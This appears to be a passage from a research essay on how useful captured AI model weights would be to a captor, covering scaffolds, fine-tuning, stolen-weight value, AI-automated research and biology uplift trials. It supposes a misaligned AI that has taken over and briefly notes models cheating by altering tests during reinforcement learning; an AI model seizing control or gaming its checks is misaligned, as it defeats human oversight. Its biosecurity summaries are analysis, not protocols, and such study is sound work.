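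Most of PRO-LONG's runs also relied on Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, programming tools that a captor might not have. But Fox and colleagues repeated part of the work with Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from Moonshot, in a public scaffold with about 200 lines of code and one tool. They tested it on NetHack, an old computer game where a player can make more than 10,000 moves before dying. Over five successive games, the full log raised Kimi's average best score from 5.1 to 11.3 per cent. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a captor's position, and it shows that a very small scaffold can be useful.

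The strongest independent check on an outsider's scaffold comes from ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that Land built alone, with AI assistance, over several months in the autumn of 2025. The system collects up to 29 attempts at each puzzle. The model reads the grids as text in some attempts, sees them as a picture in others, and writes a program in the rest. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then review every attempt and its reasoning, and each chooses the two most promising answers. Land preferred this to a majority vote because most attempts at the hardest puzzles make the same mistake.

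Land's system scored 72.9 per cent when ARC Prize ran it on puzzles he had not seen, compared with 54.2 per cent for GPT-5.2 Pro, the best single model at the time. It cost $38.99 a puzzle, more than twice as much as GPT-5.2 Pro, partly because many requests to the models failed and had to be resent. The system used models from three companies, and a captor may have only one, but 21 of the 29 attempts came from GPT-5.2. Land had no access to any company's weights or internal software, so he worked with less than a captor would already have.

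### Programming and other familiar work

Games with unknown rules are an extreme case. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do unaided, found almost no benefit from the model makers' own products on longer technical tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, meaning how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time, and normally uses two scaffolds of its own. ReAct lets the model act, see the result and act again. Triframe has one copy of the model give advice before each step, others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals.

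METR compared Claude Code with its own ReAct scaffold on Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with its own Triframe scaffold on GPT-5. It had not tuned its scaffolds for either company's models. METR resampled the results many times to see how much chance could explain. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent. Codex was, if anything, slightly worse than Triframe, but neither difference was statistically significant.

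The comparison may put the products at a slight disadvantage, because the companies design them for people who check on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, although no user was there to reply. METR also thinks that it adapted the products only roughly and that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 specialised for Codex, might have done better. METR ruled out a shortage of tokens as an explanation, because giving Opus 4.5 four times as many in Claude Code barely changed the result.

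*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reaches a similar conclusion about success rates. With the same model, the share of programming tasks solved differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, but the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A captor with plenty of chips could ignore the extra token use, but one with a few servers might get only a fortieth as much work from them with an inefficient scaffold.

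These results are compatible with the large gaps on ARC-AGI-3. METR's scaffolds already had the basic functions, including tools and a view of earlier results, while the Standard harness lacked some of them. This difference cannot fully explain the gaps, because Claude Code also has tools and notes and still did far worse than the scaffold from Zeng and colleagues. Companies train their models heavily on programming, so the models can probably organise such work themselves and need more help from the scaffold in an unfamiliar environment. If so, a captor without the scaffold would lose little when producing ordinary software, but might lose a great deal when trying to understand the AI's own unfamiliar machines.

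### Tacit or merely unpublished

Most of what these builders learned had not been written down, but it could be. OpenAI's explanation of Sol's low score takes a few paragraphs, and any programmer could act on it. The missing knowledge was relational, as it was with Kimi K2. OpenAI says it had seen the same mistake before in other people's tests, so the mistake was common even though the settings were available to any customer.

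Land's findings were harder to obtain. He tried nine ways of writing a grid as text and found that a poor choice reduced performance by roughly 10 per cent. Slightly distorted pictures worked better than perfect ones, and telling the model how to reason made the results worse. He can only guess why the distorted pictures helped, much as the laser builders disagreed about how their device worked. But others can copy the technique without knowing why it works, and Land published his code, his failures and more than seven million lines of records.

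Published code can also carry a skill that its readers lack. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached that score on 25 games using a scaffold built on PRO-LONG. The figure is the developer's claim about its own product, and it is not comparable with the 30.16 per cent in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which comes from the official harness and unpublished games. If the claim is roughly right, though, another team reproduced and extended PRO-LONG within months, whereas nobody Collins interviewed had reproduced a laser from written sources.

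Some judgement probably remains tacit, because someone has to read a long record of a failed task and sense whether the model, the scaffold or the installation is at fault. Personal contact may also help, since Fox and colleagues thank ARC Prize for discussions as well as computing credits. Papers are more likely to describe successful scaffolds than failed ones, so these cases may make the skill look easier than it is.

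But a scaffold builder can practise cheaply. Every run produces a score, and even ARC Prize's most expensive run with Astra cost less than $50,000, while PRO-LONG's run with Fable 5 cost about $1,500. Symbolica AI, another outside company, reported 36 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6 on the day ARC-AGI-3 came out, although it may have prepared beforehand. Under these conditions, builders can quickly reinvent even tacit skill. To learn as fast, a captor would have to create his own tests with answers he could check.

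### Whether better models need less help

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews ways to improve a finished model, such as tools, better prompts, scaffolds, choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on better data. To compare them, it estimates how much more computing power in training would have produced the same gain. If a model trained with *C* units of computing reaches a certain score with the improvement, and would need *C*′ units to reach it without, the gain is *C*′/*C*.

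Most of the improvements helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some helped more than a twentyfold increase. The fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training, though some improvements made the model much more expensive to run, sometimes by a factor of a hundred or more. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate, and many of the gains applied only to narrow tasks. Their broader conclusion, that a wide range of people could improve a model they had not trained, has held up well.

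Since then, developers have built some of these methods into the models. In 2023, prompting a model to think step by step improved its results on many tests more than a ninefold increase in training did. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this technique, which began outside the model, became part of OpenAI's o1, which reasons without being asked. It expects the best scaffold ideas to be built into models too. A captor who takes a recent model therefore gets some skill in the weights that he would once have had to add.

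Newer models have also outperformed older scaffolded systems. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026, well above Land's system, and Land had predicted that the advantage of a fixed design would shrink. On the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, the best score rose from 0.5 per cent in March to 62.7 per cent in September. More reasoning can also reduce a scaffold's advantage. On DiG-bench, a set of 21 text games with hidden rules, Astra won 11 games in a basic harness at medium effort and 19 at maximum effort. In the scaffold from Zeng and colleagues, it won 19 at medium effort and 21 at maximum effort.

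Good scaffolds still help the strongest models on tasks near the limit of what models can do. Zeng and colleagues' scaffold added about 40 points to Claude Code's score with both Opus 4.8 and the stronger Fable 5. Training a model for its makers' scaffold could also make the weights harder to use without it. OpenAI already trains its models to expect retained reasoning, and Fox and colleagues suggest training models and scaffolds together. An AI that designed both for its own use might make the model depend on its scaffold much more. The captors' best hope would then be a model that can write its own scaffold, as Astra partly did when ARC Prize let it run code.

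### Full performance and a useful fraction

A score of 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 may understate how useful a poorly scaffolded model is. ARC Prize divides the human baseline number of moves by the model's and squares the result, so a model that needs twice as many moves scores 25 per cent. A model that finished every level with 26 per cent more moves than the baseline would score about 63 per cent. ARC Prize also stops a model that has used five times the human number of moves, whereas a captor could let it continue.

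Slow play only partly explains Astra's lower score in the Standard harness. ARC Prize counts 167 cases, each a game at one effort setting, that Astra solved in both harnesses, out of 480 if Astra played all 80 published and semi-private games at all six settings. Astra's scores with the Provider Adapter show that it solved nearly all the semi-private games there, so it must often have failed to finish games in the Standard harness.

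A captor who can recognise a good answer can overcome some failures by trying again. With GPT-5.5, PRO-LONG averaged 41.2 per cent in a single run and 60.1 per cent when the best of five runs was taken for each game. The improvement was limited because PRO-LONG could not solve some games in any of the five runs. Repeated attempts suit work the captor can test, such as writing software, but are dangerous when a mistake does lasting harm or warns an enemy.

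Matching the performance the makers got from the model matters most to a captor who has to compete with them, or with the AI itself, while the AI still runs in the scaffold that it or its makers designed. Even a small disadvantage may make him lose, as it may for a country that copies a fighter plane and then fights the country that invented it. Someone who wants a medicine, a repair or a translation of the AI's records needs the captured model only to do better than people could without it.

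## Adapting a captured model and training its successor

A good scaffold makes a captured model more useful but doesn't change its weights. The captor may want to change them because the model refuses some of his requests or has no information about his equipment. If the makers keep improving their models, he will eventually need a successor. Small changes to a model are now cheap, and the methods are public. Training a new model still takes chips, data and experienced people, which the captor doesn't get with the weights.

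### From prompting to training a new model

The easiest way to adapt a model is to change its instructions. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND report, gives the example of a new prompt format, which one person could explain to another in a few sentences. Companies may keep such tricks secret, but captors can find their own by trying many prompts and comparing the results, as Land did with his distorted pictures.

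Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves. The captor collects requests together with the answers he wants, and a program adjusts the weights to make such answers more probable. A common shortcut leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to add to them. A 4,096 by 4,096 query matrix, like the one described earlier, contains about 16.8 million numbers. If the correction is the product of two smaller matrices, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096, the program trains only 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many.

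Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call fine-tuning and similar methods "relatively cheap and straightforward to implement", even for small teams or individuals. A company is more likely to keep its training examples secret than its method. Choosing examples takes some judgement, because training on a narrow task can make a model worse at other tasks, which a captor will notice only if he tests for it.

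Large-scale reinforcement learning is harder. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The trainers need a way to recognise a right answer but don't have to write it out. The basic method is public. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a report on using it to train R1, a model that reasons before it answers.

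A captor who wants to do the same needs a large supply of tasks and a way to score them that the model can't cheat, for example by altering the tests its program is supposed to pass. He also has to run the model and update its weights together, on many chips. A fault like the one that put Thai words into Claude's answers spoils only some answers in ordinary use, but during reinforcement learning the model could learn from the spoiled answers, and the fault would then affect the weights.

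Training a new model from scratch takes the most skill. It involves choosing an architecture, preparing the data, and predicting from small trials how a large model will behave. The software may run to tens of thousands of lines. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, another of its models, put the computing cost of the final training run at $5.6 million. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, DeepSeek said this figure excluded earlier research and trial experiments, and analysts have estimated its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Another team could try to repeat the final run from the published description. But DeepSeek's staff presumably learned from the earlier experiments which designs to avoid, and a report on the finished model contains only part of what they learned.

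People who train large models say much of the work is finding out what goes wrong. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that most progress comes when researchers "scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again". In one incident at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the crashes to a single obscure debugging setting in about two hours, which the company says would normally take two to three days. A technical report would hardly mention such a fault, because it depends on one company's machines and software. A captor with different machines would have different faults, and would need people or a model able to find them.

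### What the weights leave out

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use "algorithmic insights" to mean both ideas and the practical details of making them work, but not the weights, raw data or computing power. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but a training recipe may exist in internal documents, messages, slides, code on developers' computers and employees' memories.

Someone who copies a model's weights can use the model immediately, but it stays as it was when he took it. Learning a better training method would help him with every model he trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore consider some insights more valuable than any single model, though only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to use them. They imagine a thief who had learned how to train models with reinforcement learning from human ratings of their answers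 before the method was published. He would have had no model to run, but he could have made every later model of his own more useful.

A captor with the weights alone can probably work out the architecture, but he can't tell from them what text the makers used, how they cleaned it, or which experiments failed. He could try to make up for missing insights with more computing power, but the amount needed rises quickly. According to an estimate cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a captor whose methods were three years, or four and a half halvings, out of date would need 2^4.5, or about 23, times as much computing power to train an equally good model. This assumes that more chips can replace every missing insight, which may not be true.

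It is less clear how much of this knowledge is tacit. Participants in a RAND workshop thought some of the most important insights, such as the central idea of the transformer, are compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. If so, the main barrier is secrecy, and the knowledge is what Collins calls relational.

Anthropic also appears to think that competent readers could use a written account of what sped up its research. In autumn 2026 it let METR study how much AI was speeding up that research, and it had the right to remove confidential information before publication. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, explained in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly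 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also called the information commercially sensitive.

But those readers would be other AI developers, who already have trained staff and large numbers of chips. The RAND workshop doesn't show whether anyone else could use stolen insights, because nobody there tested this. Its twenty experts judged how thieves might obtain insights and how companies could stop them.

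The precautions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe would also make captured people less useful. In their stricter security levels, a company divides its insights into compartments so that no single employee knows them all. At the strictest level, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. They admit that this is hard to reconcile with AI research, which often requires combining insights from several fields. Similar divisions slowed the Soviet biological weapons programme. A captor who seized one researcher from such a company might get only one compartment's knowledge.

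### How much stolen weights are worth

Stealing a model gains a captor little if he can download one that is nearly as good. Banerjee applies this argument in *Why Steal Model Weights?* to states that might steal from an American company. He thinks another country might pay $100 million or more for the weights, but doubts they would be worth much if open-weight models were only a couple of months behind. The thief couldn't earn much by selling access to the model either, because he would have fewer chips and higher costs than the company. Banerjee wrote the post in about an hour, so his figures are guesses, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes.

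On this view, the value of stolen weights is how much more the captor can do with them than with the best model he already has. They are therefore valuable when he has no close substitute. Banerjee makes an exception for an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. He suggests that if such a model made research five times as fast, a country that was behind could use it in its own laboratories and might overtake the leader.

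Anthropic's unreleased models come close to this case. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that, since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of tests had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. The models behind the acceleration were internal, including three whose training ended between July and October 2026, and no outsider could download them. Staff who used the most capable one said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI.

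A thief would probably gain less from such a model than Anthropic does, because part of the benefit comes from the people, data and chips around it. The staff's estimates came from informal polls and interviews, and they are far above the measured doubling in the pace of progress. Both could still be right, because speeding up one part of a job leaves the rest as slow as before. If AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast, the whole job goes 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*) times as fast, which is about 2 when *k* = 12 and *s* = 0.55. The model might speed up a much smaller share of a thief's work if his experiments have to wait for a few scarce chips.

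People trying to regain ground from a misaligned AI would have a much larger gap to close. They might have copies of the open-weight models published before the AI took over, but nobody would have published the AI's later models. A captured model could be years ahead of anything else they had, and it would be valuable even if they never managed to train a successor.

### Why open models are only months behind

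Banerjee's premise is roughly right for released models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

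The lag depends on what the tests measure. Open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the LessWrong forum, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also mentions that private tests could overstate the gap. People who run them on an open model may have to use another company's installation, and a faulty installation can make a good model look poor, as the Kimi K2 case showed.

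Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses the Arena leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the top closed model led the top open one by 3.3 per cent, up from 0.5 per cent in August 2024. If that is a percentage of the top rating of about 1,500, the lead is about 50 points, and under the usual formula for chess ratings people would prefer the closed model in about 57 per cent of comparisons. Many users would therefore hardly notice the difference on everyday questions.

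If AI developers depended on skills that nobody could learn without working beside them, their rivals would probably be years behind. A lag of a few months suggests that the insights spread quickly or that other teams rediscover them. But the rivals also had help from the leaders:

- Researchers change employers and take their knowledge with them. They also talk to friends at other companies and speak at conferences.
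- Developers publish technical reports and sometimes code. Even a closed product can show that a new approach works, as the first reasoning models did.
- A developer can train its model on the answers of a rival's model, a method called distillation. The new model then picks up some of the other's abilities, although its makers may not know how the rival trained them.

Epoch's estimate can't separate these causes from independent rediscovery, and the difference matters if the technology belongs to an AI, which would have no employees to lose and no reason to publish. Anyone with the captured weights could still distill the model, since they could generate as many answers as their chips allowed. They might get a smaller or cheaper model with many of the same abilities, but they would not learn how to make a better one.

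A newcomer would also need longer than four months to discover the same insights. The companies that publish open-weight models had already been working on the same problems as their rivals, so they had broad experience to draw on, as did the engineers who built their own centrifuges.

### Expertise that no person holds

The captors in the weapons cases could look for people who knew how to do the work. Iraq found German centrifuge engineers, and the Soviet Union had people to teach Vector's virologists. If AI systems developed the next generation of AI with little human help, there might be no one with that knowledge to hire, kidnap or question.

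Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much of a developer's code its own model writes. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. The figure includes only lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude, and it probably understates the true share, because the tracking misses some of Claude's lines and other software generated some of the rest. It does not measure who understands the code. Engineers set the goals for that code and review the results.

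A newer measure comes closer to measuring expertise. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company used a scale from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. "Leads" means AL4, where the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction under human supervision. More than 90 per cent of the work was at or above AL3, where the AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. None of the work was at AL5.

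Anthropic derived the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, so it depends on what staff wrote down and how the company classified it. A company preparing to sell shares also has an interest in impressive figures. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* observes that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. METR's study is an exception because outsiders did the analysis, but its readers can't check most of the evidence. One of its conclusions, as McCandlish summarised it, is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

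Anthropic's tests suggest that judgement is the largest part still left to humans. The company asked several Claude models what they would do next at 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone off course. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. It preferred the best model's suggestion 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 per cent for the best model the previous November. For 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. A Claude model judging Claude models may be biased, but the second result shows that it didn't favour them automatically.

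So Anthropic's researchers could still explain most of what their company does, but there are early signs that this may change. One employee said they had not written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are individual remarks, but skills decay without practice, as they did among the makers of Fogbank. Human review has also become a bottleneck, which gives staff a reason to read less of the code.

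Fewer beginners are also learning the work. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that juniors' share of the company's technical hires fell from 27 to 9 per cent. Nuclear weapons designers needed five to ten years working beside senior colleagues, and a field that stops taking apprentices will eventually run short of experts. Anthropic has not reached that point, as its technical hiring still grew in absolute terms and only about a third of its machine-learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Anthropic's agents also spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to respond, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*.

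If AI systems did eventually take over the work, the former human experts would still be useful for a time because they would understand the methods in use when they stopped working. Their knowledge would become less useful with each later change of method, so faster progress would make it obsolete sooner.

An AI's expertise might be easier to capture than a person's in one respect. Running a model doesn't change its weights, so whatever a group of models has learned must be in those weights or in stored files, such as code, notes and records of past work, and a captor can copy all of these. A captor who takes the model that did the research has also taken the researcher, unlike anyone who stole a bomb design. Banerjee adds that a model trained on its developer's internal documents, or one that kept learning while it worked, might carry some of the developer's secrets in its weights.

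The captor would still need the right weights and the right files. A model that the AI built for a narrow job might lack the knowledge to train another. Files could be very hard to follow without the model that wrote them, since it would have had no reason to explain things for human readers. Much of the skill might also be communal, as it was in the biological weapons programmes. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A captor with enough chips for a hundred agents would have the same expert model as the makers but could not reproduce the whole organisation, and would have to find out which parts he could do without.

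## Whether a model can teach its users the missing skill

A captor who has the makers' model but not their organisation can ask the model what to do, which nobody could do with a blueprint. Collins's laser builders had to visit or telephone someone who had already built a laser, and those who didn't know what to ask didn't get the answer they needed. A model trained on the right records could explain how long the capacitor lead should be to anyone who described the laser's fault.

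A model should be best at supplying what Collins called relational tacit knowledge, which somebody could have written down but didn't. With somatic knowledge, a model can describe a movement or comment on a photograph, but the learner still has to practise. A model should therefore help more with work on a computer, which it can often do itself without teaching anyone, than with work at a laboratory bench.

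### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the most careful laboratory test in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, eight weeks to learn five standard tasks. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants received a list of goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions or teacher. They worked alone and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

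The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference that small.

The trial could also have missed a real benefit by chance, because so few people finished. When planning it, Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8 per cent would succeed without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

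Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that people with AI were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have made no difference or even lowered the chance of success, but a very large benefit is unlikely. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. For the three central tasks together, the upper end of the interval was 2.35. Only 6.6 per cent of novices succeeded without AI, so even if AI multiplied that rate by 2.35, more than four in five would still fail.

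AI seemed to help people get further. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often proposed the wrong sequences and materials. The AI group first requested materials earlier but was no more likely to request the right ones.

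Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video lets people see how someone holds a flask, which a written answer has to describe. The AI group's opinion of the models fell between the second and eighth weeks, while the other group became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

One result counts against the tacit barrier itself. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because it requires sterile technique and the ability to see whether cells are healthy, which people usually learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the people without AI taught themselves in eight weeks. Practitioners may teach a skill in person only because it is convenient, even though a newcomer could learn it alone with videos and a well-stocked laboratory.

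The trial counted how many individuals succeeded, but a captor may need only one person to succeed, who can then teach the others. If each novice independently has a 6.6 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.934²⁰, or about 74 per cent. However, the participants had suitable equipment and materials and did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project.

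*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller study at the Los Alamos laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience were asked to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a common three-day procedure. Three of the five who could use OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur about 26 per cent of the time.

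After a second attempt, four of the five participants with AI had succeeded. The paper reports three of five for the other group, but its counts add up to two. Biologists helped participants who got stuck, so the final totals are weak evidence of what a model can do alone.

The observations may be more informative than the scores. In early trials, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that accepted speech and video, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. Such errors seemed to disappear with o1, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. A model may have learned about ordinary laboratory equipment from the makers' published manuals. A public model would have no manuals for machines that a misaligned AI had designed for itself, so a captor would need the captured model or its records.

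### The same subject on a screen

AI helped far more when novices answered biology questions on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard questions and programming tasks from eight tests, some of which took up to 13 hours. They report that novices with access to several models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87).

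That figure appears to be an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the number of right answers. Accuracy rose roughly three-and-a-half-fold, from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. That is still a large gain, and the assisted novices beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time.

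The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology knowledge, models alone scored 60.5 per cent and assisted novices 42.2 per cent. Assisted novices' higher scores compared with unassisted novices therefore do not show that they had learned much biology. They could copy a correct answer from the model, or change it to a wrong one. In laboratory work, copying the model's text is not enough, because the novice has to produce living cells.

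AI gave almost no benefit in the one test where everybody received the key research paper. Novices without AI scored 58.2 per cent and those with it 53.4. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the paper turned a search for information into a reading exercise. If they are right, much of the gain in the other tests came from finding explicit knowledge faster. The evidence is weak, though, because the human participants in this test accidentally received incomplete instructions.

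Feedback is also slower at the bench. A faulty program often fails within seconds and prints an error message, whereas cells may die days after a mistake with no sign of the cause. The model also has only the information its user reports. A laser builder asking for help might have described his circuit perfectly but not mentioned the length of the wire, because he did not know it mattered. Photographs could fill some of these gaps, but 40 per cent of the AI group in Hong and colleagues' trial never uploaded one, and those who uploaded more were no more successful at growing cells.

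*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of this research by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), concludes that AI mainly helps with digital tasks and that physical work remains a substantial barrier. It also warns against directly comparing estimates from different kinds of study. The people, tasks and statistics behind the 4.16 and 1.42 figures all differed, so the difference between them does not measure tacit knowledge.

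They expect people with some university training in biology to gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. A captor would therefore benefit if its scientists were competent and lacked only the makers' particular experience, as in the successful centrifuge programmes. Neither Hong and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested such people with AI.

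### Whether the barrier was overstated

Brent and McKelvey (2025) question whether the tacit barrier was ever so high. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, they argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and so create a false sense of security. They examine a Norwegian ultranationalist who made an explosive through complex chemical syntheses, along with past efforts to document how to produce dangerous viruses. From these cases they list what a technical project needs to succeed, all of which a language model can put into words.

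They then questioned three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus from commercially made DNA. They judged the models' guidance accurate and concluded that models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical skills without joining a laboratory. But it is a single case, chosen because the man succeeded, and it concerns chemistry. Success in chemistry may not carry over to biology, since Aum Shinrikyo made a chemical weapon but failed with biological ones. The dialogues show that the models could give correct instructions, but they don't show that a novice could follow them. The summary of the paper mentions no laboratory test, and Brent and McKelvey were far better placed than a novice to recognise a good answer.

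Hong and colleagues' trial gives some support to both sides. Many unaided participants succeeded at growing cells, which suggests that assessors had overestimated one tacit skill as a barrier. But more than nine in ten participants, with or without AI, failed to complete the central tasks in eight weeks, so instructions alone were not enough in that time. The trial used models that are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating its results as a worst case.

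The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, lists "previously tacit knowledge acquired with decades of experience" among the things that language models can help users replace. This goes further than the trials support. A model might well be able to tell users what a strange result means, but the trials so far provide little evidence that it can replace a trained hand or a team used to working together.

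According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. That is a sensible response to uncertainty, but it is not evidence that the models would have given such help.

Robots could do the manual work that a novice lacks the skill to do. Chan and colleagues report that a laboratory robot assembled DNA correctly from scripts written by an OpenAI model. In another system, AI models controlled a two-armed robot that grew cells about as well as people do. This extends black-boxing by building some of the judgement, as well as the movement, into the equipment. Someone still has to obtain the robot, set it up and repair it, which fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that new machines require new skills. A captor who seized a working automated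 laboratory along with the model that ran it would have much less to learn than one who seized the model alone.

The same dispute has begun over nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) argue that models trained on scientific papers and technical manuals may guide inexperienced staff through work that once needed experts. They cite Montgomery, who doubts this because states have often struggled to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programmes. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is different because it is so widely used that most states will already have people who can work with it. They compare this to Ukraine, where hobbyists who raced drones became the core of the military's drone operations.

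Allison and Herzog's reply answers only part of Montgomery's objection. Staff may know how to use a chatbot and still work for managers who punish bad news, as Aum's did. Their simulations also explore what would follow if a model helped with nuclear engineering, but do not test whether it does. The Nth Country Experiment had already suggested that three good physicists could do most of the design from a library, so a state that replaced those physicists with a model would still need plutonium and factories.

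### Help with AI engineering

Running, adapting and training AI models is work done almost entirely at a computer. A captured model can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, so its captor may not have to learn the skill at all.

Anthropic asks each new Claude model to make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The company says a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

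These are a company's figures for its own product, and they don't show how far a person could get in several weeks. But the task closely resembles one captors might face. If they had a slow program that ran a captured model correctly, they could ask an AI to write a faster version for their own chips and check its outputs against those of the slow one.

Anthropic also describes a more open project, in which Claude agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise the training of a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's result alone and the result of training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer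 cleanly to full-sized models.

Agents did much worse when nobody gave them a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to chips for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version as if for a leading conference. One gave it 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

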